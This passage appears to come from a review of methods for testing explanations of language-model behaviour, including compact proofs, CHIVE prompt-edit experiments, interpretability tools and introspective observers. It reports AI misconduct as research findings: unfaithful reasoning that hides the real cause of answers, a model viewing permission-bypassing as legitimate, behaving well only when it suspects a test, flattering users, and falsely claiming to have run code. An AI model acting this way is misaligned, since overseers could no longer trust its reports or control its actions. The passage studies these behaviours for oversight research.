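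| Explanation | Probability given to each seen result | Accuracy | Probability given to each unseen result | Fruitfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted closely to the seen data | 0.9 | 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.5¹⁰ = 0.001 |
| More general | 0.8 | 0.8¹⁰ = 0.11 | 0.8 | 0.8¹⁰ = 0.11 |

An explanation fitted closely to one dataset is more accurate on that dataset than a looser one, but much less fruitful. For example, "Neuron 221 responds to questions about songs" fits the Quora sentences but doesn't help predict how the neuron responds to sentences from Wikipedia.

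The formula for fruitfulness doesn't specify which unseen data to use, and the choice can reverse the result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow *x*_I to come from the same source as the old data or from a new one, including cases chosen to try to refute the explanation. Friedman and colleagues' simplified models would have high fruitfulness on new strings with familiar patterns and much lower fruitfulness on strings with unfamiliar ones. A fruitfulness score therefore means little unless the tester also says where the data came from.

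Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be hard to vary, meaning that no small change would improve the balance between fit and complexity:

balance = log P(*x*_T | *E*) − *complexity of E*

They suspect that explanations based on sparse autoencoders often fail this test. A researcher can always enlarge the dictionary or allow more features to be active at once. Some features also have so little effect on the model's behavior that they can change without anyone noticing.

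### The case for compact proofs and its limits

Proofs like the one for the algebra networks are called compact proofs, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider them a promising way to evaluate explanations. (Jaburi also worked on the algebra proofs.) The method can use an explanation from any source, as long as it describes a mechanism. A guarantee close to the network's true accuracy shows that the explanation fits, and a short calculation shows that it is simple. Running the network on every input gives a perfect guarantee but takes the most computation, while "the accuracy is at least 0%" takes none and is useless. A good explanation makes the guarantee tighter for the same amount of computation, or reduces the computation without making the guarantee looser.

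Compact proofs also avoid the main weakness of held-out tests. The guarantee for the algebra networks covers all 14,400 questions, so the explanation cannot fail unnoticed on an unfamiliar one. This is possible because there are a finite number of questions, each with a known answer.

The method has worked only on small networks. In 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote that nobody knew how to obtain useful guarantees for much larger ones, where many features overlap and interfere with each other. The calculation has to use the worst possible value for each small difference between the real network and the idealised one, and in a large model these values can easily add up to more than the right answer's lead over the other answers.

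A compact proof also supports only the parts of an explanation that it uses. If an account of the algebra network included a false story about how the neurons developed during training, the guarantee would be the same. The property to be proved must also be defined mathematically, which is easy for "names the correct rearrangement" but hard for "flatters the user". Researchers also can't list everything that users might type, so they still need experiments to test explanations of how a language model behaves in real conversations.

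## Experiments on behaviour found in real conversations

An experimenter can take a real conversation, change one detail of the prompt and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this with CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses, proposes causes and tests them by editing the prompt. Because the causes aren't planted, they should be closer to the ones that matter in ordinary use than planted causes are, such as a made-up hint attributed to a Stanford professor.

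### From an odd answer to its cause

CHIVE works in four steps:

1. The target model answers several thousand prompts, 30 times each. About nine-tenths of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The rest come from public datasets in which the model has tools or special instructions.
2. An AI investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. It writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, which stays the same from then on.
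3. The investigator edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways. After each edit, the target model answers another 30 times, and a second AI model uses the yes-or-no question to count how often the behaviour occurs.
4. An AI judge reads the whole record and scores, from 1 to 10, how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation. Only investigations that average at least 8 go into the test data.

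In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 to one less than "max", then adds "min". So randomNum(10, 2) picks a number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, which gives 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It treated "max" as the upper limit in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, Gemma made the same mistake in only 1 of 30.

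The investigator also tried other edits:

| Edit | Responses with the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename both parameters "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename them "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Rename only "max" | 17% |
| Rename only "min" | 7% |
| Remove all the surrounding code | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining the arithmetic | 73% |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | 43% |

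The explanation is that names suggesting limits mislead Gemma. "Upper" and "lower" still cause many mistakes, so the meaning of the names matters as well as the exact words. Removing the rest of the script made no real difference, so that code was not what confused the model.

The investigator's written report isn't fully reliable, though. In it, the investigator rejects the idea that Gemma was avoiding criticism of the code, because the mistake persisted when the prompt asked for bugs, but gives little weight to the fact that this request cut the mistake by half. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes, so they score predictions only against the measured effects of the edits.

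### How large an effect has to be

From each investigation, Karvonen and colleagues take up to four claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points, count it as false if the change was at most 15, and discard it if the change was in between. Renaming both parameters changed the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. Removing the surrounding code changed it by about 6, so a claim about that edit would be false. The request to look for bugs changed it by 44, so a claim about the request would be discarded.

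The wide gap makes errors from chance less likely. With 30 responses before an edit and 30 after, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points, so chance is very unlikely to produce a change of 50 points. The false claims are also plausible, because the investigator thought each of those edits was worth trying.

The researchers then removed claims with a vague mechanism, edits that changed several things at once, and effects that did not recur when another AI agent made the edit from scratch. They also balanced the true and false claims. This reduced Gemma's 4,433 claims to 1,294. The remaining cases have unusually clear causes, so they are probably easier to explain than most behaviour. The researchers report that their main conclusions were the same without the filters.

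Editing a prompt changes its wording as well as its meaning, so even a large effect may not come from the change the experimenter meant to test. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence, with the gender left alone, changed 14.1% of the answers. The difference, about 137 changed answers against 130, is too small to distinguish from chance, so the swaps don't show that the model relies on gender.

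Yang and colleagues recommend comparing every edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text. The share matters because, on one medical question, paraphrases that altered 5% of the text changed 6% of answers, and those that altered 60% changed 14%. When they applied this comparison to an earlier study of medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. None of the five involved gender, and all came from adding expressive language, such as "really" and exclamation marks, to prompts for the smaller of two models.

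These results don't prove that gender has no effect. The medical advice study had only 100 cases, and some paraphrases may have altered the meaning. Counting changed answers can also miss a consistent bias. In another experiment, Qwen3-32B read biographies and judged whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average. The shift was small and rarely reversed the answer, but its direction was consistent.

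CHIVE's threshold of 50 points is far above the average effect of a paraphrase, but some prompts may be much more sensitive than average. The other edits to the same prompt partly address this concern. Removing the rest of the animation script changed far more text than renaming two parameters did, and Gemma still made the mistake. This is good evidence that the names matter and that Gemma was not just reacting to any change in the prompt.

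### Written reasoning on ordinary questions

Experiments with planted hints have shown that a model's written reasoning, the easiest explanation to obtain, can omit the cause of its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found the same problem without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, and whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River.

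The river is in India and the Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "no" to the first question, reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. The same reasoning implies "yes" to the second question, but there the model argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents and again answered "no". It answered "no" in 198 of 200 responses to the first question and 126 of 200 to the second. Its reasoning never mentioned the order of the two names, although reversing them changed the argument.

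Arcuschin and colleagues tested 4,834 such pairs, with ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met all of these conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points on questions of that type.
- The question it got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against this leaning.

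| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 0.04% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025. An earlier version of the study reported rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, which fell when the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions. The current figures could still include some ambiguous questions, but they also omit many kinds of unfaithful reasoning. For example, a model that gave consistent answers for a reason it never mentioned would pass the test.

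A contradiction doesn't always show that the reasoning was unfaithful. Reversing a question might lead a model to recall a different release date for the same film, and its reasoning from each date could be faithful. This can't explain the cases in which the model cited the same facts both times and changed only its argument. Across the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, such cases made up a median of 18% of those pairs.

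Arcuschin and colleagues also found misleading reasoning behind correct answers to hard maths problems. In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every whole number *n* for which an equation has a solution. It tried one set of values for *n* = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out all larger numbers too, although its reasoning contained no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model judged this step invalid.

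CHIVE found similar cases in ordinary requests. One prompt asked Qwen3-8B to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and in its reasoning it said it chose the show because it was popular. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Someone who trusted the stated reason would have expected the same choice, since the show was just as popular.

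### Reading the model's internal activity

A model's written reasoning may never mention that a show came first on the list, but the model's internal activity might reveal it. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read this activity, including an activation oracle, which answers questions about it, and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks it down into features.

The third tool was a natural-language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model describes a pattern of activity in words, and another tries to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and the trained systems recover 60–80% of the variance. The descriptions can still contain false details. If a text mentions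 a royal dynasty, for example, the description may name a king who doesn't appear in it.

In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a claim about an edit, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true. It used either the transcript alone or the transcript and up to five calls to one of the tools. The researchers repeated the test with two other predictors. The table shows their AUC scores for Gemma's behaviour, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

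| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also didn't help when Qwen3-8B was the target model or when the predictor could make ten calls. The researchers had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't help.

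The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the transcript alone, Claude correctly judged 73% of the true claims and 74% of the false ones. When the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions were added, those figures changed to 63% and 81%. The descriptions made Claude more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect, which lowered its overall accuracy by about two points.

### What the tools left out

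The tools usually described the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour that followed, but they rarely connected the two. For 479 claims in which the edit had an effect, Karvonen and colleagues had an AI judge check the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for any statement that the feature caused the behaviour. The judge found one for only three claims (0.6%). Including descriptions for every word of the transcript, not just the words Claude had selected, raised this to 1.2%.

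Weaker clues were more common. A second judge found descriptions that supported the proposed cause for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. The clues therefore contained some information, but adding them to Claude's predictions raised the AUC by only 0.001, so Claude could already get nearly all of that information from the transcript.

In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch. Gemma used a tool to look up the goals of a channel called "xqc", although the user hadn't named a channel. The name appeared only once in the prompt, as the default setting of a different tool. The descriptions of Gemma's activity mentioned famous streamers such as xqc, so Claude concluded that changing the default would not matter, and lowered its probability that it would from 0.56 to 0.32. But changing the default removed the behaviour completely.

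The descriptions were more useful when Gemma recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text, for building a chatbot. Claude had to predict whether Gemma would choose differently if the prompt stressed that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The descriptions contained no sign that Gemma was distinguishing models that generate text from models that don't, so Claude lowered its probability of a different choice from 0.50 to 0.25. That change was in the right direction, because Gemma's recommendation stayed the same.

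Similar tools have done better on models with implanted secrets. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested models that hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internal activity. On models that follow a hidden instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that natural-language autoencoders helped AI investigators discover why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. But in Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark of models with implanted habits, the most effective tools used helper models to write varied prompts for the target model.

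The CHIVE researchers have a convincing explanation for the difference. If the secret word is "moon", the idea of a moon may show up in the model's activity although the word appears nowhere in the conversation, so it stands out. But when Gemma misreads randomNum, the names "max" and "min" are already in the transcript. The investigator needs to know whether they caused the mistake, and can't tell that just by finding them in the model's activity.

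### How far the negative result reaches

The predictors were allowed to read Gemma's activity but not alter it, because a predictor that could edit the prompt or the activity could more or less run the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. The test therefore doesn't evaluate methods that intervene inside a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one such method on Claude Opus 4.6, which was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit with a mouse in a description of the model's activity, converted the description back into activity and used the difference to steer the model. It then switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

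The highest possible score is also unknown. Some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit, and an AUC of 0.81 might leave little room for any tool to improve predictions. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that the causal link may be in the activity but current tools can't find it, or that finding it may require access to the model's weights.

Anyone who can run the model can answer these questions by making the edit, so the test matters as a proxy for harder cases. In a comment under *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the work, one of its authors (apparently Samuel Marks) gives the example of a model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested. Researchers who wanted to check this by editing prompts would need a scenario that offers a chance to do serious harm and still looks real.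 He expects internal tools to be most useful where such experiments are impractical, but counts the CHIVE result as evidence against their reliability.

This affects how to read system cards, developers' reports on their tests of a new model. In a blog post about CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues discuss the statement that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. The statement is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it viewed this differently, which is a claim about a cause. They recommend treating such claims as only suggestive when they rest on readings of the model's internal activity. They also note that most system cards don't report what someone could have concluded from the transcript alone.

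### Training models to predict themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's results to train models to answer "yes" or "no", after a conversation, when asked whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about the effects of edits, taken from investigations by Claude. They trained the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 claims from investigating itself, so it couldn't have been copying a more capable investigator.

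Both models became much better at predicting the effects of new edits, including edits to conversations from an automated tool that stages risky situations. Their AUC scores came within 0.03 of those of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts. When the researchers restored the claims they had filtered out, the trained models did slightly better than Claude, especially on claims with vague mechanisms. So better predictions than Claude's were possible, at least for those claims.

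The training also carried over to planted hints, which it had not included. The researchers asked each model whether removing a hint would change its answer. The hint had influenced the answer in half the cases.

| Model and hint | Influenced answers recognised, before | After | False alarms, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100% | 82% | 100% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, hint on an exam question | 99% | 83% | 99% | 53% |
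| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, hint on an exam question | 19% | 45% | 1% | 1% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always said that the hint mattered, and Qwen3.5-397B almost never did. After training, both could partly distinguish answers the hint had influenced from those it hadn't, though the larger model still missed most of the influenced ones. The training transferred more broadly than Hase and Potts found.

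Training models to write explanations worked less well. The models learned to imitate the investigator's reports, which list causes along with experiments and their results, but they had not run any experiments on the new conversations they wrote about. Karvonen and colleagues gave the models' explanations to five AI predictors, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Explanations from the untrained models made no difference. Those from the trained models helped the weakest predictors but misled the strongest, because they contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

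If only the weaker predictors had been tested, the training would have looked successful. The result also contrasts with the gains that Mayne and colleagues found for untrained models. Those models explained judgements about short records, whereas CHIVE's conversations are often long and contain many possible causes, which makes a correct explanation much harder to give.

### Whether a model knows more than an outsider

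The explanation-swap test by Mayne and colleagues could not show whether a model's explanations drew on private information about its internal state or on knowledge of its habits, which another model could learn from the same data. To distinguish the two, Karvonen and colleagues trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, then trained fresh copies of both on an equal number of claims about Llama. If models had privileged access to themselves, each should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, but neither did.

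A model's own explanations had a small advantage in the swap, but the other model had not studied the target model's behaviour. In the cross-training test, the outside model learned about the same habits and the advantage disappeared. Together, the results suggest that the advantage in the swap came from knowledge an outside model could acquire, although the two experiments used different models and tasks.

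Karvonen and colleagues are less certain about whether models have privileged access in general. They cite an earlier study that found privileged access with the same two models, using planted hints, and another that found none with a different pair. They suggest that with conversations as varied as theirs, models may need more training data before any private information becomes useful.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a large advantage for a model that examines itself. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a second role, called the observer, which shares the assistant's weights and answers questions about the assistant's behaviour. Training rewarded the observer for answers that matched what the assistant did, and some training questions came from CHIVE's method. The researchers then tested whether the observer could detect misbehaviour, such as changing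 an answer to please the user or falsely claiming to have run code.

| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| More capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

The last two models are larger than Qwen3.6-27B and learned from the same data, but they don't share its weights. The researchers take these models' low scores as evidence of privileged access. However, both did much worse than an outside model without this training. They may already have been poor at reading transcripts, or the training may have harmed them, so the gap of more than 0.2 probably exaggerates the benefit of shared weights. The cross-training test was fairer in this respect because it used two models of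 the same size, tested both directions, and had outsiders that performed about as well as Claude.

The observer may still have access to something the transcript doesn't show. It outperformed the other methods most when the assistant had changed its answer to suit the user's opinion or its own values, which often leaves little trace in the text. The questions also differed from CHIVE's, because the observer had to recognise what the assistant had done, while Karvonen and colleagues' models had to predict what an edit would change. A model could plausibly have access to internal information about the first but not the second.
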